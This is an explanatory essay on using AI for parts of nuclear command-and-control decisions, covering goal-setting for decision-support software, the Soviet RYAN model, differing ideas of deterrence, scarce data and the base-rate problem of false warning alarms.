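# Partial AI support in nuclear decisions and the problems it creates

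## What does it mean to give AI part of a nuclear decision?

Partial AI support in nuclear decisions means using artificial intelligence for some of the steps that lead to a decision about nuclear weapons, while a human makes the decision itself. Software might sort readings from warning satellites, estimate whether an adversary is preparing an attack, or draft possible responses for a president to choose from. Engineers call such software a decision-support system. It gives a human an assessment, forecast or recommendation to accept or reject. It would work inside, or close to, a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces.

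No one is seriously proposing to let a computer make the launch decision itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, places that idea at one end of a range and calls it absurd. At the other end, staff in nuclear commands almost certainly write reports with word processors that use AI to complete their words, and nobody objects. The contested uses lie in between, and people easily lose track of which ones they are arguing about. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the question at the White House in 2021, complained in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people often restate a proposal to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). He thinks this broader position is profoundly wrong.

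"AI" also covers technologies that fail in different ways. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) distinguishes rule-based systems, which follow instructions that programmers write for given conditions, from machine learning, which extracts patterns from data. A rule-based system is reliable only when its inputs fall within its rules. The most capable learning systems, including the language models behind chatbots, handle a far wider range of tasks, but they sometimes produce false statements that sound confident, and users usually cannot trace how an output was produced. Rule-based systems have been part of NC3 since the Cold War, so the present debate is about machine learning.

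### Deterrence and the kinds of escalation

Nuclear weapons serve mostly as threats. A state deters an attack by convincing a possible attacker that the punishment would outweigh any gain. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive an attack to carry it out, so planners care a great deal about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. States usually rely on missile submarines for this, because they are hard to find at sea. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines strategic stability as a situation in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its forces.

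Missiles in silos stand in fixed places, so a state that waits for the first explosions may lose them. Launch on warning is the practice of firing them after sensors report an attack but before the adversary's warheads explode. The leader then has minutes to decide, and if the sensors are wrong, a launch meant as retaliation starts the war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that a state that gave up its silo missiles would reduce the danger of a false warning, whatever software read its sensors, because it would no longer have to launch missiles within minutes. The harm an AI error can do therefore depends on the state's nuclear forces as well as on the software.

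Escalation, the step from one level of conflict to a more dangerous one, can be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent. It is deliberate when a leader intensifies the conflict knowing how the other side will take it. It is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as with a malfunction, a strike on the wrong target or a launch without orders. It is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but the other sees the act as more threatening than intended. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives an example of inadvertent escalation in which AI plays no part in nuclear command. One side lets an AI system attack satellites that guide the enemy's conventional weapons. The satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, so the enemy concludes that a nuclear attack may be coming.

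A launch on a false warning does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because the leader intends to launch but believes he is responding to an attack. Su and colleagues use the term "inadvertent nuclear use" when they discuss faulty warning systems.

### One decision, from sensor to order

Films show a president and a button. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes something much longer. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, follows American doctrine, which divides nuclear command and control into five functions:

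- **Force management** is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces and weapons.
- **Planning** is the writing and revision of plans for using them.
- **Situation monitoring** is the collection, assessment and circulation of information on forces, possible targets and world events.
- **Decision-making** is the assessment, review and consultation that precede an order to use nuclear weapons.
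- **Force direction** is the carrying out of decisions, including decisions to stop an operation or to disable weapons.

Force management and planning go on every day, long before any crisis. AI could support this work by predicting which part of a missile is about to fail, so that crews replace it in time, or by working out the best flight path for a cruise missile. A leader in a crisis chooses mostly among plans that staff wrote years earlier, so software that helped shape those plans has already narrowed the choice, even though tasks like these don't look like nuclear decisions.

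Suppose an infrared satellite registers a hot plume over an adversary's missile field. The first task of situation monitoring is to establish whether the plume came from a missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists several ways AI could help. Software can classify an object by its speed, shape and altitude. It can compare the infrared signature with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor. It can also combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture, which human analysts may be too slow to do in a crisis.

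Combining data from several sensors does not help if one error corrupts all of it. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer of the US nuclear command system, and the computer reported an attack. A realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that an AI system integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. Nothing in good exercise data looks broken, so a fault detector would probably not have helped either, and somebody had to look outside the data to recognize the error.

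If the plume is a missile, the next step is to judge what the launch means. It could be a test, a strike on a third country, or the start of a general attack. Agahi observes that AI may be good at detecting a launch but still lack the political and military context that would show whether it is a threat. The assessment at this stage also draws on earlier events. According to Saltini, AI could identify launch preparations in satellite images and might distinguish between types of attack.

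The leader then faces a choice that Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, described to ChinaTalk as attacking now, riding out the incoming strike, or doing something else. AI could recommend options by flagging targets that matter little to the political objective or that other weapons have already destroyed. He doubts that people could keep track of all this unaided in a general nuclear war, with a president deciding minute by minute. Shanahan adds that the time available ranges from minutes under launch on warning to days or weeks in a slower crisis. A machine's ranking of options is more like an adviser's memo when there is a week to question both.

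Force direction comes last. The leader's order passes down a human chain of command, which must deliver a genuine order and prevent a launch without one. No known arrangement lets a leader launch missiles directly by pressing a button. Software could play a part in this stage too. Vaddi imagines a president, about thirty years from now, approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their own targets. A human would have made the first decision, but no one would have approved each individual strike. He notes that the United States has no such autonomy in its nuclear delivery systems today.

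Real systems are less orderly than this chain. Shanahan reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could do so. An image-recognition program built for conventional targeting, or a language model that an analyst uses to work through a problem, can influence an assessment that later reaches a nuclear planner with no indication that AI was involved. A state can therefore give AI part of a nuclear decision without anyone deciding to. Language models seem more likely to influence nuclear advice this way than through a formal programme, and a rule that covers only NC3 equipment would not apply to it.

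### The public record of use

Claims about AI adoption range from "no evidence" to "racing". Much of the disagreement disappears when documented use, plans, and inferences are considered separately.

Most of the documented uses of AI in nuclear decisions are old. Saltini writes that during the Cold War, rule-based systems helped with the logistics of launch orders and with missile targeting and guidance, and that early-warning systems were partly automatic. American early-warning systems are still semi-automated, according to Agahi, and human operators interpret what the equipment detects. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* stated in mid-2025 that the public does not know how any particular country uses newer AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control.

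The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp gave the fullest recent judgement on the United States, telling War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" in the defence department. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp did name one area of nuclear progress, the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Guarding a network against intruders is a real use of AI, but it is very different from using AI to inform a president about what is happening.

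Plans are easier to find. In 2024, according to Agahi, the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified reports, and issue alerts with a confidence score. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The alerts should work whether an analyst checks each one, a human only supervises, or the process is fully automated. The article does not tie the engine to nuclear command, so its use in nuclear warning is an inference, although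 a tool that tracks missile threats would be an obvious source.

Official statements about the nuclear forces themselves are short. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with AI subordinate to human authority. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the integration of AI next to the modernisation of NC3 and the replacement of all three parts of the nuclear force at the command's symposium in the summer of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. That wording leaves unclear whether the AI is going into NC3 or into systems alongside it.

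Shanahan quotes Cotton's testimony in his article, yet writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state even intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He may well be right about deployment, but the claim about intention looks too strong. Saltini records that Cotton had also spoken of AI within NC3 that would automate the collection and processing of data and speed up its sharing with allies.

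In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association asserts that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control, but he names no system. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 from government documents, contracts and commanders' remarks. It predicts that the intelligence tools used in Iran will reach the nuclear arsenal through "left of launch" work, meaning efforts to predict or prevent a missile launch before it happens. Both may turn out to be right, but their evidence is about where militaries are heading.

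The public record on China and Russia is even thinner. Su and colleagues point out that NC3 in China refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure for warning, planning, decision and control. Two governments could therefore make the same statement about "AI in NC3" and mean different things. Secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude from a state's silence, because a state that had put a learning system into its warning centre would have good reasons not to announce it.

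### What supporters expect to gain

The main promise of AI support is that it could give the leader more time to think. A missile's flight time is fixed, so the leader could use any minutes that analysts save. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that even a few minutes matter a lot, and that an advanced model might combine the intelligence faster than people do and perhaps more accurately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* counts this among the stabilising effects of AI. Kimball instead predicts that AI will reduce the time available for human judgement. Faster analysis gives the leader more time if the deadline stays the same, but less if commanders on either side use it to act sooner. Cotton's phrase, "accelerate decision-making", sounds more like the second case.

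Supporters also expect AI to reduce warning errors, which come in two kinds. A false positive is an alarm without an attack, as in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported an American missile strike that did not exist. A false negative is an attack that goes unnoticed. Making a given detector more sensitive catches more real launches but also causes more false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector, which the Defense Innovation Unit is seeking through a tender that asks companies to demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. Those improvements have not yet been demonstrated.

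A more modest hope is that AI could help train officers. Saltini suggests that language models' tendency to make things up could even be an advantage in war games, because officers would face situations that no planner had thought of. Some of the scenarios would be unrealistic, but that does little harm in an exercise, and people who have practised with strange cases may cope better with a real one.

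AI could also improve monitoring of arms control agreements, make warheads safer and more reliable, and tighten control over who can get access to a weapon. Vaddi adds that better tracking of mobile launchers might let the United States assign one nuclear weapon, or a conventional one, to a target that now needs two or three nuclear weapons, and perhaps keep a smaller arsenal as a result.

These benefits carry very different risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests, as a rough test, that an application is safer if little depends on it, commercial firms already pursue something similar, humans have time to review the output, there are clear criteria for judging it, and operators can isolate a failure and limit the damage. Predictive maintenance does well on all five counts. Early warning, where supporters hope for the greatest benefits, does badly on two, because much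 depends on it and humans have little time to review the output.

### The rationality question and four others

A larger hope than better information is that AI might make leaders more rational. Deterrence theory assumes that leaders hold back from attacking when they expect to lose more than they gain. Psychology gives reasons to doubt this assumption, since people tend to take greater risks to keep what they have than to gain something of equal value, and political leaders often overestimate their control over events. AI, which does not feel fear or fatigue, might correct such errors. It might also introduce new ones if officials trust it more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency known as automation bias.

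In a 2021 chapter on AI and deterrence, Nobumasa Akiyama, a Japanese scholar of nuclear policy, raised questions that remain open even if the machine reasons without a flaw. The first is which objective its reasoning should serve. Winning a war, preventing one, protecting an ally and saving a government can call for different acts in the same crisis, each rational for its own goal. The second is whose objective it should be. A president, a general staff, an allied government and the population at risk of attack do not all want the same thing, and Akiyama suspected that even the highest leaders may not be clearly aware of their own goals, which shift as events unfold.

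His third question was whether anyone could ever make such a decision with full information, and he said in an aside that no such situation exists. His last question was whether full transparency about nuclear arsenals would make an unequal relationship more stable. Two states with large, well-protected forces might be reassured by seeing everything the other has. But a state with a few dozen missiles that are safe only while hidden would learn that its rival could destroy them all, which would give it a reason to fire first in a crisis.

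## What goal should the machine pursue, and who sets it?

Software that ranks a leader's options needs an objective, which is a rule that scores every predicted outcome. A delivery company can give its route planner a simple objective, such as the fewest kilometres. Even setting the sensitivity of a missile detector involves a small choice of this kind, between more false alarms and more missed attacks. The choice is much harder when the software recommends what to do after the alarm.

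A leader in a nuclear crisis wants to avoid war and, if war comes, to limit the damage, perhaps by destroying enemy missiles before they are launched. The leader also needs allies to keep believing the promise to defend them. The rival will probably survive the crisis with nuclear weapons, so the leader has reason to preserve a working relationship with its government.

These aims conflict. A strike on the rival's missiles may limit damage, but it starts the war. Bombers sent to an ally's airfield may calm the ally and alarm the rival. Johnson (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, observes that a state may even feel less secure after promising to defend an ally, if it takes the need for the promise as a sign that the threat is greater than it had thought. He also calls judgements about an adversary's interests and resolve "context-bound and changeable",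 so a list of aims may be out of date within a month.

Goal ambiguity means there is no clear, stable and agreed objective to give such a system. A small calculation shows that better sensors do not remove this ambiguity.

### The same facts, two rankings

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A rival has moved missile launchers out of their garrisons. A decision-support system scores three responses from 0 to 10 on two aims, where 10 is best. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If *w* is the weight on avoiding war, the weight on limiting damage is 1 − *w*, and the total is:

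total = *w* × (score for avoiding war) + (1 − *w*) × (score for limiting damage)

| Option | Avoiding war | Limiting damage | Total if *w* = 0.7 | Total if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Disperse forces | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Strike launchers | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

The system recommends holding fire and ranks the strike last when avoiding war has a weight of 0.7, but it reverses the whole order when that weight is 0.3. The launchers are in the same place in both cases and the system predicts the same consequences for each option, so the order changes only because of how much somebody cares about each aim.

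Even a small difference in the weights can change the recommendation. Holding fire ranks first when *w* is above 0.5, dispersal when it is between about 0.43 and 0.5, and the strike when it is below about 0.43. A president who tells the staff that both aims matter "about equally" could mean 0.42, 0.47 or 0.51, and each would produce a different recommendation. People rarely know their values that precisely, so whoever enters the number makes a decision that the president has not made.

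The system could combine the two aims by estimating how likely each option is to lead to war and how many people would die, then choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths. That would remove the weights, but someone would still have to decide whose deaths to count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that holding fire carries a 10 percent chance of a war that kills 60 million people on each side. Striking first makes war certain, but kills 5 million of the leader's own people and 20 million of the rival's. If the system counts only its own side, it would choose to strike, because that means 5 million expected deaths instead of 6 million. Counting both sides would reverse the choice, since holding fire means 12 million expected deaths and striking means 25 million. Someone would also have to decide whether to count deaths in allied countries, and the calculation would still leave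 out an ally's trust and a government's survival.

### Leaders who do not know their own goals

Asking the leader for the weights will not solve the problem if Akiyama is right that leaders may not know their own goals. His reasons concern politics more than computing.

One difficulty in setting the machine's goal is that deterrence has conflicting requirements. A state has to threaten its adversary while also convincing it that its core interests are safe if it holds back, and without humiliating it so badly that desperate action starts to look attractive. Success is also hard to verify. A commander can tell whether a target has been destroyed, but when an adversary does not attack, nobody can be sure why. Leaders can also practice deterrence for decades without deciding what they would want if it failed.

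Akiyama also finds the phrase "national interest" much less informative than it sounds. Politicians treat it as the highest standard of policy, but they may struggle to say what it requires in a particular crisis. The adversary may be equally unclear about its own aims, so a system that models it as pursuing a fixed goal could precisely specify a goal the adversary does not have.

Goals can also change within minutes. In the invented example, a leader might start the day with a weight of 0.9 on avoiding war. If a report then arrives that missiles are on their way, avoiding war no longer seems possible, and the weight may fall towards zero. That change is reasonable if the report is true, but a false report corrupts both the leader's beliefs and the leader's objective, and a system that follows the new weight will recommend the strike.

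Leaders are guided by more than goals. Akiyama notes that fear, which economists might class as a source of irrational calculation, can also restrain people from using force, and that moral limits influence decisions without anyone spelling them out. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, decision-makers departed from standard procedure a couple of times, and some people credit those departures with helping to avoid nuclear war. A system following an objective written before the crisis would have had no basis for departing from it.

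Akiyama argues all this without testing it on actual leaders. Part of the argument has also become outdated since 2021. He was thinking of narrow systems that optimise one preset goal, and he asked whether leaders could describe their aims in a form that a machine could use. Language models accept instructions in ordinary words and can ask the user to clarify vague ones. That makes it easier to communicate a goal, but it doesn't help a leader who has not decided on one. If the user leaves the goal vague and asks for a recommendation anyway, the model's answer implies some balance between the aims, and that balance may vary with the state the model is advising.

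Leaders' past decisions offer too little evidence for a system to learn its goals from them. Companies can infer customers' preferences from thousands of purchases, but there have been few nuclear crises, and each choice reveals little. A leader who held fire in the invented example would show only that the weight on avoiding war was above 0.5. It could have been 0.55 or 0.95, and the two might lead to opposite choices in the next crisis. No leader has ordered nuclear retaliation against a nuclear attack, so history gives no example of the choice that matters most. It is also unclear whether past leaders' preferences should bind the present one.

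Human advisers also work with vague goals, and governments have survived that. But when two aims conflict, a human staff can leave the conflict unresolved in a memo, where the leader can see it, while a single ranked list from a machine hides it.

### The Soviet attempt to put the balance of power into one number

The Soviet Union reportedly built a system of this kind. Its intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to look for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, according to a historical study by the CIA (1997). The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. A computer model was part of the programme, or at least closely connected to it.

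*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, contains the fullest public description of the model. The US government declassified most of the review in 2015. According to the review, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the small group that ran the country, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without such a tool.

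The model held 40,000 weighted elements. They reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program combined everything into one index. It fixed the total power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it:

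| Soviet score | Reported meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

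The index measured Soviet power relative to American power, not American intentions. KGB analysts treated it as a measure of danger because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A bad year for the Soviet economy or a good year for the American one would therefore have looked like a step towards nuclear war. A rise of one eighth in American power would have lowered the index from 45 to 40, even if nothing had changed in the Soviet Union and no one in Washington had thought of attacking.

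The safe level of 60 came from the model's experts, according to the review. Three general secretaries of the Communist Party, who would have had to act on the number, died between November 1982 and March 1985, so a threshold that suited one of them could easily have stayed in place after his death. Leaders could also have responded differently to the same score. At 45, a leader who cared most about avoiding war could have seen a reason to negotiate, while one who cared most about limiting damage could have seen a reason to prepare to strike first.

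The Board suspected that the model's format made it persuasive. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and a program that was supposed to measure a confusing situation scientifically may have appealed to them.

The instruction to look for an attack also affected the human side of RYAN, because people who are asked only for signs of danger tend to report them. In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB offices in NATO countries to report on attack preparations every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. None of the political officers in London who worked on these reports believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and they thought their own office might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy the demand.

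The review qualifies many of the figures with "reportedly", and censors removed passages identifying its sources. According to one sentence, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40, but the censors blacked out the preceding words, so a reader cannot tell who made the claim or how firmly. Other details on the same page cast doubt on this claim. The model apparently had no connection to military operational plans, the Board found no evidence of contingency plans based on its results, and the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear". The Board described its whole account of the war scare as a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

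Other sources support parts of the story. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* records that in early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a computer program that was already several years old to estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, points to an article from the period about a Soviet method that "cataloged and computerized" the balance of forces. The Archive suggests that the article may refer to a computer described by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain. But Gordievsky placed that computer in the defence ministry, and the Board described a KGB model.

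East German records complicate this account. According to the National Security Archive (2014), notes of meetings between Soviet and East German security chiefs show that the KGB received money for 300 new RYAN posts. The notes also hint at worries about a lack of "clear-headedness" in the whole effort. A memorandum by the Stasi (1984), the East German security service, describes talks that August about a new KGB system for detecting war preparations.

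Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, goes further and concludes from former Warsaw Pact archives that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983, when the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 supposedly brought the two sides close to nuclear war. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, also thinks RYAN probably did not play a central role in that crisis, though he notes that the Soviet archives remain closed.

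Miles and the Board could both be partly right, since a model that ran on economic and military statistics might have been operating before the network of spies and indicators was. The KGB probably had some program of this kind, and its results were probably gloomy. The precise scores depend on the 1990 review, and nobody has shown that they drove a decision. The model is better evidence of how a government can turn an assumption about its rival into a number than of how close the world came to war.

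### When two states mean different things by deterrence

Even if a state settled its own objective, its rival's system might follow different ideas. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Western and Russian understandings of "deterrence" already differ. In Western usage, to deter mainly means to threaten a response. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to restraining or holding back. It covers active steps to limit an opponent before an attack, and it combines nuclear, conventional, diplomatic and informational measures in peace as well as war.

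The two traditions also differ on uncertainty. Russia's 2024 policy document on nuclear deterrence calls for keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Zatsepina describes Western thinking as favoring transparency and a shared understanding that each side is vulnerable. The same ambiguity could therefore count as success in the Russian tradition and as a warning sign in the Western one.

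In another hypothetical crisis, Russia moves conventional missiles forward to hold NATO back. A Western system that treats deterrence as a threat of later punishment might classify the move as preparation for an attack, because nothing has happened yet that Russia would punish. NATO then keeps its own forces still to show restraint. A Russian system that expects a determined opponent to take active measures might classify the stillness as weakness or as an attempt to hide something. The result would be inadvertent escalation even though both systems worked as designed, because each would give its leaders a reason to take another step. Zatsepina similarly warns that a system trained on Cold War assumptions could classify compliance with a treaty as strategic weakness and recommend a larger arsenal.

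People make such mistakes without computers. Zatsepina cites a long-running Western belief that Russia wants low-yield nuclear weapons because the United States lacks an equivalent and would have to either give in or escalate. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, specialists on the Russian military, found no such reasoning in Russian strategy. In their reading, Russian planners expect the United States to show restraint because it has limited interests in a distant regional war.

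Zatsepina's case that AI makes matters worse therefore depends on what software adds to an old problem. It could repeat one interpretation across thousands of assessments, deliver it faster than anyone could question it, and make an analyst's assumption look like an objective result. Those effects are plausible but not inevitable. The same software could analyze a crisis under both ideas of deterrence and show where the interpretations differ, which few human staffs would have time to do. Zatsepina acknowledges a similar hope, that AI might help each side understand the other's motives and red lines, but she thinks this depends on trust and transparency that the nuclear powers currently lack.

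Her analysis is conceptual, as she states, and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Her closest thing to direct evidence is a 2021 statement of intent by experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre. They wrote that AI should help analyse the situation for decisions on strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final decision. That is partial AI support, but it leaves open which idea of deterrence the software would contain.

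### Showing the trade-offs without ranking the options

If the trouble comes from the ranking, a designer could leave it out. The system would show the leader how each option performs on each aim, and the leader would choose. In the example of the three responses, the screen would show the first two columns of scores but not the totals.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board made a similar argument about American intelligence. In 1984, analysts told the president in two formal estimates that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. The board later criticised the estimates for offering one confident conclusion on thin evidence. It wanted analysts to set out a few possible explanations for Soviet behaviour, such as propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, or a real fear of attack. They would then give each explanation two separate weights, one for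 its likelihood and one for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. Real fear might have seemed the least likely explanation in 1984, but it was the most dangerous one to dismiss, because an American exercise could then have provoked an attack that both sides wanted to avoid.

This format would improve on a single score. It shows the leader an unlikely but catastrophic possibility, and it makes clear that the choice between holding fire and striking depends on values. A designer could also add a control for changing the weights, so that the leader could see the recommendation change at 0.43 and 0.5.

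Someone still decides what appears on the screen, however. Suppose the staff considers a fourth response, which is to pull forces back and offer talks, and the system scores it 8 on avoiding war and 1 on limiting damage. Holding fire scores 9 and 2. A sensible designer might remove the fourth option, since it loses to holding fire however the two goals are weighted. But if the screen also had a column for the future relationship with the rival, the offer of talks might score 9 and holding fire 5. The fourth option would then deserve serious consideration, but a leader who saw only the first two columns would not know it had existed.

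The Board's format also contains a choice of objective, because its second weight measures the risk to the United States. An analyst in Bonn or Tokyo might have assigned different weights to the same three explanations, and the calculation leaves out the risk to Soviet civilians. That may be the right standard for an American president, but the president should know that someone chose it.

Before a crisis, leaders themselves could decide which outcomes the system must always show, whose losses it counts, and who may change the list. Allied governments could ask for their own column. Leaders would not have to supply exact weights, which avoids the hardest part of Akiyama's problem. But they would have to spend time designing a screen they hope never to use, and accept a less comfortable answer than a single recommendation. The Board concluded that analysts would give policymakers a better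 sense of risks only if policymakers insisted on it.

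## What can the machine not know?

Even after leaders have chosen the columns on the screen and decided whose losses to count, software must fill those columns with predictions based on data. Data on nuclear war are scarce and partly secret, and they don't show what the other side intends, which is what a leader most wants to know.

### A war without examples

Machine learning needs examples, and there are many of missile launches, because states test missiles regularly and infrared satellites have recorded the plumes for decades. But the only nuclear attacks in history were on Japan in 1945, when Japan had no nuclear weapons to fire back. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there is "zero actual data" on which signs would reliably precede a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Hand-written rules don't solve this problem, because the analysts who write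 them may not know the signs either. Horowitz et al. think a learning system could at most report that some behaviour is outside the norm.

*Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, extends the argument to language models, which have no record of nuclear launches to learn from. Decades of strategic theory, crisis histories and thrillers do describe nuclear war in detail, however, and the models have presumably trained on much of this text. They can therefore write fluently about a nuclear exchange, but what they write reflects how people imagine one.

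Near misses should be the next best source of data, but the records of them are incomplete. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated several for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They found that until June 1980 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the warning centre, had kept no records of the occasions when its own computers or communications equipment produced false information. Its spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year. Records of other incidents were kept secret. A false alert on 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012, through the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and its details were still classified then. Zatsepina suspects that the known cases are a fraction of the total. Software trained on them would base its advice on an incomplete record, and its output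 would not show what was missing.

Developers could use data from other crises or from peacetime to make up for missing data on nuclear crises, but *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) warns that a system trained this way is more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear crisis. In a crisis, aircraft disperse, submarines leave port and commanders change their routines. Most of this would look abnormal to a system trained on peacetime data, even when a state is taking precautions only to survive.

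The largest gap is in knowing what an adversary intends, and more sensors would not close it. Intelligence services can count bombers on a runway, but Horowitz and colleagues observe that the leaders who would order an attack may not have made up their minds, so there may be no intention to detect yet. A state preparing to strike first may also look much like a state that fears a first strike and is preparing to retaliate.

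In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. William Odom, then military assistant to the US national security adviser, reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that launches there were not unusual, but that the "fan" of one missile's track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Senior officers therefore held an emergency conference. The sensors had correctly detected real missiles, but radar cannot detect the purpose of a launch, which in this case was Soviet troop training.

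### Uncertain, or confidently wrong

Gaps in a machine's knowledge do less harm when its output shows them. An officer who sees "heat source, cause unknown" on a display has a reason to look further. If the display reads "missile strike" instead, the officer may not notice that this is an interpretation of the sensor reading.

A confidence score is supposed to show how likely a program is to be right. The scores are calibrated if events rated at 90 percent happen about nine times in ten. Weather forecasts can be checked against thousands of days, and a program that identifies missile plumes can be checked against test launches. There is no comparable way to check a program that estimates the chance that a nuclear attack is under way, because every case on record has the same answer, that there was no attack. A score of 90 percent on that question is therefore an extrapolation.

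Two Cold War systems reported nonexistent attacks with very high confidence. According to Wright (2015) in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, an American radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack in 1960 with 99.9 percent certainty. In 1983, the Soviet Oko satellite system reported American missiles with the "highest" confidence. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Oko's display should have shown what the satellite had measured, a flash. They acknowledge that the officer would then need an extra step to work out what the flash meant.

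### What an alarm is worth

How much to believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Statisticians call this probability the prior, or the base rate. The figures in the following calculation are invented.

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the checks made when there is no attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack being under way at any one check is 1 in 100,000. Ten million checks would then include about 100 attacks, and the detector would catch about 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance that any given alarm meant an attack would be about 1 percent.

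Now suppose a severe crisis in which the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100. Among 100,000 checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the same detector would catch 990 of them. It would also raise 99 false alarms in the 99,000 checks without an attack. Of the 1,089 alarms, 990 would be real, or about 91 percent.

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

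For this detector the last term is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. If the odds start at 1 to 99,999, the alarm raises them to only about 1 to 101. A salesman could truthfully call the detector "99.9 percent reliable" because it stays silent 99.9 percent of the time when there is no attack, even though about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Whatever the Greenland radar's 99.9 percent figure measured, it is easy to confuse a detector's reliability when there is no attack with the chance that an alarm is real.

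At real warning centres, the base rate of attack is very low. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which American officers assessed a detection that might threaten North America. They also counted 3,703 routine conferences, many about heat sources that merely resembled a missile. No conference in either group concerned a real attack.

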